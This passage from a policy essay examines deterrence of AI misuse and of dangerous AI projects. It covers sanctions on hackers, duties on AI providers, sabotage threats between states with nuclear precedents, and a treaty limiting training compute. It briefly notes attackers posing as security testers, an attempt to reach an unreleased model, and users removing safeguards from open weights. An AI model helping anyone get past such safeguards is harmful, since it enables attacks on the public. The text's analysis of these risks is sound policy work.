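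Cases that cross borders can take much longer. A Russian man accused of infecting freelancers' computers without AI in 2016 and 2017 did not come under an American court's jurisdiction until August 2026. Help Net Security's *Russian man indicted for spreading malware to 80,000 freelancers* (2026) reports that police in Cyprus had arrested him in May 2025. The US had to wait until he was in a country that would hand him over, and many suspects never visit such a country.

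The United States has used charges and sanctions against a North Korean scheme that places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. The workers send most of their pay to the North Korean government, which spends it on weapons programmes. The Hacker News' *OFAC Sanctions DPRK IT Worker Network Funding WMD Programs* (2026) describes how they use AI to create those identities. The US Treasury sanctioned six people and two organisations in March 2026 and another ten people on 28 October. CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme* traces some of the October targets' transactions back to 2024 and January 2025, so the sanctions came at least 21 months after those transactions.

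The scheme continued through repeated rounds of sanctions, which suggests that the sanctions did not deter the North Korean government. Helpers in the United States are easier for law enforcement to reach. Otto (2026) reports in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* that in October federal authorities charged 14 people and raided dozens of sites in Texas where helpers kept laptops for the workers.

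### Whether indictments and sanctions reduce state-backed hacking

Nobody has shown convincingly that threats of enforcement deter cyberattacks. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, write that it remains unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks. Researchers cannot count the attacks that a threat prevented, and a rise in hacking after an indictment might have been larger without it.

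Hacking indictments seldom lead to a trial. The Internet Governance Project counted 39 American hacking indictments of absent defendants since 2014, 14 of them involving state-backed hackers. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) concluded that charges may deter some individuals from working for particular states, but that arrests are rare and the charges mainly inform the public about hacking operations. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2019 that it saw no sign that the indicted groups had become less active, according to TechTarget.

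Sanctions are also rare compared with attacks. Between 2019 and 2025, the EU imposed cyber sanctions on only 17 people and four organisations, partly because all 27 member states must agree. *Fighting cyber attacks with sanctions* cites about 88 reported operations between states in 2020 alone. Even an identified hacker can therefore expect to avoid EU sanctions.

The effect of sanctions seems to depend on the target. In September 2025, RUSI, a British defence think tank, asked officials and researchers to assess sanctions against state-backed hackers. They thought asset freezes and travel bans unlikely to deter intelligence officers, and noted that some sanctioned Russian officers had received praise at home. Sanctions had restricted Iranian hackers' access to Western technology and finance. North Korean hackers still stole cryptocurrency but found it harder to turn into usable money. With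 China, sanctions on individuals had done little, but the threat of wider economic measures had somewhat influenced negotiations over intellectual property theft in 2015.

These are the judgements of anonymous participants, some of whom had worked for the governments that impose the sanctions. They are plausible, though, because each effect depends on what the target stands to lose. The Chinese government has a lot of foreign trade to lose, while a Chinese intelligence officer may have no foreign bank account. Participants also thought that sanctions have less effect when they are announced long after an attack, and that criminal groups are more vulnerable than intelligence officers because public exposure makes the groups' partners distrust them.

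### Making suppliers responsible

When offenders are hard to deter, a government can put duties on the companies whose services they need. These gatekeepers can prevent an offence by refusing to cooperate, as when an accountant refuses to approve false accounts. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argued that such duties make sense if ordinary penalties cannot deter the offender and gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to intervene. In his account, gatekeepers must also be able to detect the offence at reasonable cost and stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the offender has.

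A provider is easier to deter than a criminal because it gains less from the crime. The hacker in the earlier example expected to make $100,000, but a provider might earn $2,400 a year from his account. An expected penalty just above $2,400 would therefore be enough to make the provider close the account if it knows what he is doing.

Providers can also act before harm occurs. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI in 2026 after a user described plans to kill his former girlfriend. Police arrested him in May, about two months after the chats began, and he pleaded guilty in August. Detecting plans early could stop even an attacker who is willing to die.

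Restricting the most capable models may help too. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. It also reports that one criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased model and failed. But the company is assessing its own safeguards, and it can't count misuse it failed to detect.

Some suppliers accept legal duties in principle. Anthropic (2026), for example, has proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and disclose incidents. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images already makes providers responsible for having adequate safeguards against misuse by their users.

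The main objection is that such duties burden lawful users. If a provider expects a $1m penalty whenever a customer uses its model in a serious attack, it would close an account worth $2,400 if it saw more than a 0.24 percent chance of an attack. It would be willing to turn away about 400 lawful customers to exclude one attacker. A regulator could reduce this problem by penalising a provider only for failing to take specified precautions, much as a negligence rule does.

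Security work is especially hard to separate from crime. GTG-1002 posed as security testers, so a provider that refused all similar requests would also turn away people who protect hospitals and banks. Anthropic used Claude to investigate the campaign. A provider could give verified testers wider access, but the testers would lose some privacy, and independent researchers might struggle to qualify.

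### When the weights are public

Gatekeeping largely fails once a developer has published a model's weights, because users can then remove the model's safeguards and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see their requests or cut off their access. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) quotes the security professor Lim Jong-in, who points out that anyone can download and modify some weakly protected Chinese models. Strict duties on hosted services may push criminals towards such models.

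A legislature can still act before a developer publishes a model's weights. It could require the developer to test whether users could remove the safeguards, and forbid publication if the model would then give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon. The rule would not affect weights that are already public or that a developer publishes in another country. It would also deny the weights to lawful users who need to run the model privately or adapt it.

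Criminals who run their own models may still need services from other companies. In July 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned a man who sold tools for disguising malicious software and a private network service that hid ransomware gangs' locations. The service had advertised on criminal forums since 2014, according to *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*. European police had taken down its website two months before the sanctions.

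Such suppliers can also find protection abroad. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the operators of Media Land, a Russian company that rents computer infrastructure to hackers, and in July 2026 it announced their indictment. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network* that an FBI official said the operators were probably still shielding criminals. Because Russia harbours the hackers, the FBI tries to disrupt their equipment, some of which is in other countries.

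Someone who runs a model from public weights leaves no records with a provider, but his crime can still leave other traces. A bank robber who plans with a model he runs himself still has to pass the bank's cameras, and someone who wants to build a weapon still has to get materials from sellers who can refuse or report him. A hacker in a country that shields him from prosecution can avoid both risks, so the threat of punishment is weakest for crimes he can commit entirely from a computer.

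## Threats of sabotage between states and the nuclear record

A state that shields hackers from foreign courts can also shield an AI project, and no foreign regulator can make the United States or China stop one by imposing fines. A government that fears a rival's project therefore has to rely on its own spies, hackers and armed forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expects governments to do so. It argues that states can deter each other's bids for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the projects, and calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

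### Why a state would sabotage a rival's project

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country that had it alone might develop weapons so quickly that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer defend themselves. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and turn a small lead into an enormous one. Rivals would be at the leading country's mercy if it kept control of the result, and in danger along with everyone else if it didn't. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project, and a promise of peaceful use would not reassure them.

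A state might begin by secretly disrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then to military strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and to let rivals see enough of them to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They advise against heavily fortifying a project because doing so could alarm rivals.

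Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because it threatens to interrupt a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that the target doesn't need to be able to identify the saboteur, since the project is at risk either way. Anonymity doesn't reduce the damage, but it can weaken the threat. If engineers mistake sabotage for a hardware fault, they lose some weeks of work without their government learning what it should stop doing.

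The threat of sabotage is also poorly suited to promoting safety. A rival that fears domination has most reason to attack the leading project, even if it is the most careful, and extra safeguards would not protect it from attack. The threat discourages unsafe development only if the rival ties it to dangerous methods. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying it to recursion, when human oversight would be minimal.

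### Drawing a line that a rival can see

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear retaliation nearly certain, including a clear trigger, a visible attack and weapons that survive a first strike. They find that AI lacks some of these features and may lack the rest. A missile launch is unmistakable, for example, but the United States could automate AI research in such small steps that China never saw a clear moment to act. MIRI adds that developers themselves often can't predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, so a foreign government can hardly do better by spying on them.

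Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But a government loses little by leaving foreign power grids alone, so it can easily stay far from that line. An AI company moves towards the line with every better model it sells, so a vague threat may seem to cover either all of its business or none of it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose mild early sabotage to make the line clearer, which could work if the target recognises it as a warning.

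Even a visible data centre reveals little about what its owner is training there. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies who count chips may miss a better algorithm or a more efficient use of data. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less on it than American companies spent on theirs. A government might also mistake a rival's growing stock of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the rival only wanted to offer a national cloud service.

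The fear of domination makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a state would lose ten times as much from a rival's dominance as from the consequences of attacking the rival's project. If an attack would reliably stop the project, the state should attack once it sees a 10 percent chance that the project will bring dominance. Even if its estimates are accurate, nine out of ten attacks at that threshold will hit a project that would not have brought dominance.

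Inspections would reduce both errors, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without inspections. Ordinary espionage may be enough for now, since security at most labs is lax. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that people who favour MAIM might advise labs against the highest level of security, so that rivals can see more. A lab that took this advice would make relations between states more stable, but it would do without secure storage for its model's weights, a basic safeguard against theft by criminals and terrorists.

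### Stopping a project or only slowing it

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier copy of the model. Physical damage is hard to spread widely. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have damaged. In two exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly.

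Slower progress could still be valuable. If attacks come every six months and each sets a project back three months, a project that would have taken two years takes four. Safety researchers could use the extra time, unless the developer makes up for lost progress by cutting safety work first.

The threat of sabotage may not deter a state from starting a superintelligence project. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If p is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the state expects to gain 100(1 − p) − 10 from trying, so it tries unless p is above 90 percent. If the rival also destroyed other assets worth 50 whenever it stopped the project, the state would give up once p passed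 60 percent. A rival with unreliable means of sabotage therefore has to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats are useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state has to spend money and time protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it ignores repeated mild attacks, it also reveals its intentions, and other states can then justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable case for using threats to slow a rival, but a weaker case for deterrence, because it assumes the state has not been deterred.

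Critics and supporters of deterrence by sabotage also disagree about how much damage a state could do. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to weak points such as the fragile supply chains for advanced chips and data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. A rival might be able to cripple the few sites that can train the most advanced models today, but might lose that ability as countries build more of them.

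Even a state able to sabotage a rival's AI development might not do so for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders could decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will work by multiplying three probabilities, which he presents as personal judgements. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China will then launch attacks that delay American development by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. He takes the product, about 25 percent, as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But the second step already includes a six-month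 delay, so the chance of such a delay is at least 42 percent, the product of the first two probabilities. The 25 percent figure is the chance that the United States also backs down.

### Finishing first and striking first

A state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks may be able to prevent the attack, so it has the same reason to hurry as a company that expects to become too powerful to regulate. If an attack is equally likely in any month and comes after 12 months on average, shortening a project from 12 months to six, perhaps by skipping safety tests, raises its chance of finishing before the attack from 37 to 61 percent.

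Hendrycks and Khoja attribute such dangers to any race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They are partly right, since states would fear each other's projects even if nobody had written about sabotage. But developers hurry because they expect an attack, and a government that announces a policy of attacking strengthens that expectation. The best counterargument is that protecting a project against attack takes time and money, so a state can't easily do that and rush the project at once.

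The rival may also feel pressure to attack early. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that each side expects the other to attack if it believes its opponent is close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. This is most dangerous if progress is sudden, because neither side can then safely wait for better information. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If he is right, states have less reason to attack, but there is also less for a threat of sabotage to deter. Delaney thinks MAIM is most plausible if the transition takes months to years, which is slow enough for a rival to notice and fast enough for the leader to pull far ahead.

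### How a leading state could make an attack less likely

A rival's motive to attack depends partly on how it expects the leading state to use its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other states that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Such assurance is difficult because the promise has to hold after the United States has become strong enough to break it safely. The government's intentions could also change if new leaders take office or if having so much power changes the current ones.

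Patell and Guest consider the two signals in Fearon's model, tying hands and sinking costs, as well as two others. The table shows why even an aggressive government might send each of the four.

| Signal | When the government pays | Why an aggressive government might imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise (tying hands) | Only if it breaks the promise | Dominance may be worth more than its reputation |
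| Money spent now (sunk cost) | Immediately, whatever it does later | It gains even more than a restrained government from avoiding an attack |
| Continuing expense (installment cost) | Later, whatever it does | The same reason |
| Deposit it can recover (reducible cost) | Immediately, but it gets the money back if it keeps its word | The deposit may be too small |

Spending money now is a poor way for an American government to signal restraint to its rivals. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 50 to any American government, and an aggressive one would gain another 100 by dominating its rivals later. A restrained government would pay at most 50 to reassure them, while an aggressive one would pay up to 150. Rivals therefore learn nothing from the spending, because an aggressive government would match any sum that a restrained one is willing to spend.

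A deposit works better because an aggressive government would lose it. In this example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 100. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. However, advanced AI might make the United States so rich that losing the chips would hardly matter, or so strong that it could take them back by force.

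More modest measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. In 2025, the Trump administration said it did not need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that an American president might also use AI-based weapons without that approval.

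Weak measures might be enough if the rival is already unsure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. The state that attacks once the chance of domination reaches 10 percent might see a 30 percent chance that the United States will gain such an advantage, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use that advantage against others. The overall chance is 15 percent, so the state attacks. If American restraint lowered the chance of use from 50 percent to 30 percent, the overall chance would be 9 percent and the state would hold back. If the state were certain of the American advantage, restraint would have to bring the chance of use below 10 percent.

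Restraint does not prevent accidents, so a rival that fears an uncontrolled AI system would need evidence about American safeguards as well as American intentions. And if restraint succeeds, the leading state no longer expects an attack and loses one reason for caution. Protecting the AI industry so well that nobody thinks an attack would work has the same effect. Mazarr proposes such resilience together with mutual promises not to attack, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends it as a way to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. These plans might well prevent a war, but they don't discourage unsafe training runs.

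### Nuclear programmes that never began

No state has openly threatened to bomb a rival's data centres over AI, so the best available evidence comes from attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The record of economic threats in those attempts looks worse than it is. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied countries' nuclear decisions between 1950 and 2000 and American sanctions against nuclear programmes. Sanctions mostly failed to stop programmes that were already under way. But after Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat credible, countries that depended heavily on the United States stopped starting such programmes. Only fairly isolated governments, which sanctions could hurt least, still tried.

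Looking only at imposed sanctions is therefore misleading. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb under the threat of sanctions. Sixteen never start, and one of the other four gives up after the United States imposes sanctions. Counting only the imposed sanctions gives one success in four, although 17 of the 20 governments have no programme. Crediting sanctions with all 17 could be the opposite mistake. If ten of the 16 would have stayed out anyway, sanctions and the threat of them changed seven decisions out of a possible ten.

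Miller addresses this by comparing countries with different degrees of dependence before and after the threat became credible. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of sanctions from the effects of other changes in the period, such as the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also examines South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States for defence as well as trade. In 1976, under strong American pressure, South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium.

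The same selection problem affects any judgement about MAIM. MIRI asks why states don't already use threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop each other's AI progress. Perhaps no state has come close enough to the threshold that would trigger sabotage, or states don't take that threshold seriously. Delaney's estimate has a similar gap because its second step requires actual attacks. If the United States held back because it expected an attack, MAIM would have worked as intended, but the second step would not have happened.

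Whether a state enforces sanctions also depends on its other interests. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of Pakistan's nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help and soon resumed aid, even though the programme continued. A government that needs a rival's cooperation on trade or a war may likewise ignore that rival's unsafe AI project.

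### When states have attacked nuclear facilities

Military threats have a shorter record. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to do either if they had fought the target before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests, all of which make the prospect of a nuclear-armed rival more frightening.

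If the pattern held for AI, the United States and China would have a strong motive to attack each other's AI programmes. Their interests diverge, they fought each other in Korea, and China's autocracy would make an American attack on China more likely than the reverse. But the United States has seriously considered attacking nuclear programmes without doing so. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 and asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate. They decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month. In 1994, the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor complex but negotiated instead because it feared a war that would devastate South Korea.

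The strikes that seriously damaged nuclear programmes hit countries without nuclear weapons, including Iraq, Syria and Iran. These cases support Wildeford and Delaney's warning that the target of an attack may be able to deter it. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power.

### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce material for bombs. Drawing on Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that Saddam Hussein started a secret nuclear weapons programme after the raid. Until then, Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have watched it. Her assessment is less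 favourable than that of supporters of preventive attacks, who often cite the raid as a success because Iraq never built a nuclear weapon.

The raid made Iraq more determined, but it also pushed the programme onto a slower technical path, enriching uranium instead of producing plutonium. Despite much inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb by 1991. The evidence that the raid shortened the time to a bomb is much weaker than the evidence that it increased Saddam's effort, because nobody knows what he would have ordered if the reactor had survived.

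Iraq's later crash programme is one of the clearest cases of a government rushing to build a bomb because it expected an attack. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and faced war with the United States and its allies, Iraq tried to make one bomb within months from reactor fuel that international inspectors monitored. The coalition started bombing in January 1991, before Iraqi engineers could finish. The episode also shows that rushing can fail when the shortcut is difficult.

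After the war, inspectors found a much larger programme than the allies had known about, including important sites that bombers had missed. They could dismantle it because Iraq had lost the war and had to admit them. Syria reacted differently: it did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, though the civil war that began four years later would have made that difficult anyway.

### Threats and sabotage against Iran

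Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Early pressure seems to have had some effect. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in autumn 2003, mainly because of international pressure. Iran had come under scrutiny after its secret facilities were exposed, and American forces had just overthrown the government of neighbouring Iraq. But Iran continued to enrich uranium, which was the slowest part of the work and, unlike weapon design, could be described as a civilian activity.

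Stuxnet and other sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it. In at least one case, Iran responded by escalating. Two days after an explosion cut the power at its Natanz enrichment plant in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than its previous high of 20 percent. It may have wanted a stronger position in the negotiations then under way, so the announcement doesn't prove that it was rushing to build a bomb.

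Iran also had reason to doubt that compliance would protect it. In a 2015 agreement, it accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Libya was an even worse precedent. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew him in 2011.

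In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, destroying much of the equipment. An early American intelligence assessment suggested that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Just before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, so outsiders knew less about this uranium, the material that mattered most, than they had before the strikes. In November 2025, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the stockpile.

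Threats seem to have helped keep Iran from building a bomb for more than 20 years. But Iran kept shortening the time it would need to build one, and it was attacked even though it had not built one. A state that treated AI the same way would avoid fully recursive self-improvement while gathering the chips, researchers and models it would need to start quickly.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

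The motive for preventive attack on nuclear programmes applies well to AI. States have considered war to keep a hostile rival from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they might fear superintelligence more. Governments have also misjudged rivals' progress on reactors and enrichment plants, and they will probably misjudge progress on software too. The American bomb project of the Second World War began as a race against a German programme that turned out to be far from a weapon. American intelligence later expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium.

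A data centre is at least as easy to find as an enrichment plant, but the same chips can serve ordinary customers one week and train a dangerous model the next. Destroying it would interrupt services that businesses and hospitals use, which makes an attack harder to justify. An attack also might not end the project. Iraq could not copy its reactor, but a developer can store copies of a model's weights in several places and resume wherever it has enough chips.

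Opponents of nuclear programmes also had much more time to respond than opponents of an AI project might. Iraq agreed to buy Osirak in the mid-1970s, and Israel destroyed it in 1981. Iran's opponents exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002 and bombed it in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. At the short end of that range, a government would have to notice the project, agree on what it meant and choose a response within months, which is less time than Iran's opponents sometimes took to arrange a single round of talks.

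When a country tests a nuclear weapon, everyone learns that prevention has failed. After North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, other governments knew that an attack had become much more dangerous. A company, however, could reach a decisive level of AI without any public sign if it used the system only internally. Its rivals might then attack too late to stop it, or hold back while an attack could still work.

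Miller's findings are more encouraging, but mainly for threats against dependent countries. South Korea and Taiwan needed American support, whereas neither the United States nor China relies on the other for its defence. A threat to withhold chips might deter a smaller country from hosting an unsafe project before it had built anything. Between the two leading powers, such a threat would work only while one needed something the other could refuse to supply.

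## International agreements, inspection and control of chips

States resort to sabotage when they have no agreed way to stop a dangerous project. An international body could provide one if it could detect a training run, decide that the run breaks the rules and get someone to stop it before it ends.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who later promoted if-then commitments, imagined an International AI Agency (IAIA) that would track the most powerful AI projects and try to stop the dangerous ones. It might be a private nonprofit or an agency founded by treaty, but either way it would rely mainly on informal legitimacy. Governments would usually follow its recommendations because it employed leading experts and argued its case well. If it thought someone was about to release a catastrophic system, it could advise governments to suppress the project, if necessary by cyberattack or the threat of force.

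An agency that only advises can issue advice quickly, but each government then has to decide whether to act, and acting may have serious downsides for it. Karnofsky suggests that a legislature could authorise the executive beforehand to act on the agency's formal recommendations. Companies that rent out computing power could also favour developers that the agency endorses, without any government action. But a private IAIA could monitor only the companies that let it in, and the least careful company has the most reason to refuse.

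Karnofsky also warned that a badly handled approach to governments could make them rush to deploy AI. Officials who learn that a rival's system is dangerous may conclude that they should deploy their own most advanced systems first. This risk is hard to avoid because the evidence that would justify banning a system often also shows that it is powerful enough for governments to want it. The agency could at least brief rival governments together and propose a plan that binds them all.

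### A treaty with a limit on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose binding limits on AI training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. The upper limit is a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and DeepSeek used about four times that limit to train its R1 model.

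To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Police and intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the declared chips until tamper-resistant devices could do part of the monitoring.

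A rough calculation shows what the chip limit achieves. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would pass the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. To reach it in 100 days, a group would need about 116 chips, costing some $3.6m, which it could hide fairly easily. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take about 11,600 chips, which need an industrial building and a large power supply. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to find a project at today's frontier than one just above the upper threshold.

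That advantage would shrink if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. They therefore want to ban some AI research as well, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A new algorithm needs no building or power line, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and intelligence. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That number is small enough to make monitoring conceivable, but few democracies today would accept such surveillance of scientists.

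An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Member states would respond to a violation first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use other means to disrupt the project. Because only two governments would have to agree, the council could move quickly against a company in a third country. But if one of the two broke the agreement, the council could hardly order a response against it, and the other would have to act alone.

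The treaty would also leave existing chips in use, so a country that broke it could start training almost at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the chips and factories were dismantled, a violator would need a decade or more to rebuild them. They accept the shorter warning time because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI, and they are optimistic that strong inspection and political will would be enough.

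They concede that the political will does not yet exist, and propose to begin with transparency and build up to the full agreement in stages. The institute's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, makes a more modest case for an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to halt AI development on demand. A government that opposes a halt today might still fund that capacity, because having it ready would save time in an emergency.

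### Inspectors who report and a council that can refuse

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates inspection from punishment. Its inspectors check nuclear material, and its board of 35 states can report a violation to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions on behalf of all UN members or authorise force. Either decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

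This procedure has been slow. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in violation in September 2005, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure. The board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test.

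The Security Council veto is an even greater obstacle for AI, since the two leading countries both have one. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Under the present rules, that would let China and the United States each block any sanction against their own country's projects. The Council could still act against a project elsewhere that both feared.

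Negotiators designed the 2015 agreement with Iran so that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. The sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China called the move invalid. An AI treaty could similarly suspend chip deliveries automatically after a complaint, if its members were willing to accept some suspensions over unfounded complaints.

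The IAEA also schedules inspections by how quickly a state could turn material into a bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month and of low-enriched uranium within about a year. An AI inspectorate would need to inspect at intervals much shorter than a training run. It would also have less to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system will be harmful.

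### How many days are left

Suppose, for illustration, that a banned training run takes 100 days, inspectors discover it on day 30, and governments need 60 days to agree on a response. That leaves ten days to act before the run ends. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, assuming that doubling the chips halves the length of the run.

| Change to the illustration | Response can begin on day | Run ends on day | Days left to act |
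|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Inspectors discover the run on day 5 | 65 | 100 | 35 |
| Governments decide in 10 days | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| The developer has twice as many chips | 90 | 50 | None |
| The developer has half as many chips | 90 | 200 | 110 |

In this case, governments take twice as long to decide as inspectors take to find the training run, so faster decisions help more than faster detection. A treaty can shorten the decision by requiring developers to declare every large run in advance, because it is easier to prove that a run was undeclared than that it was dangerous.

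Limiting chips gives the enforcer more time to act, even if it does not prevent a training run, and makes it harder for a developer to finish the run before the enforcer responds.

The response has to secure any saved copies of the model as well as switch off the chips, because the developer could use a copy to resume elsewhere. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, points out that a system that detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Daley recommends checks throughout training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated consequences such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

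### What inspectors would see besides the violation

Closer inspection gives more time to act but also reveals more secrets. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have helped to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, but they could also have been used for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

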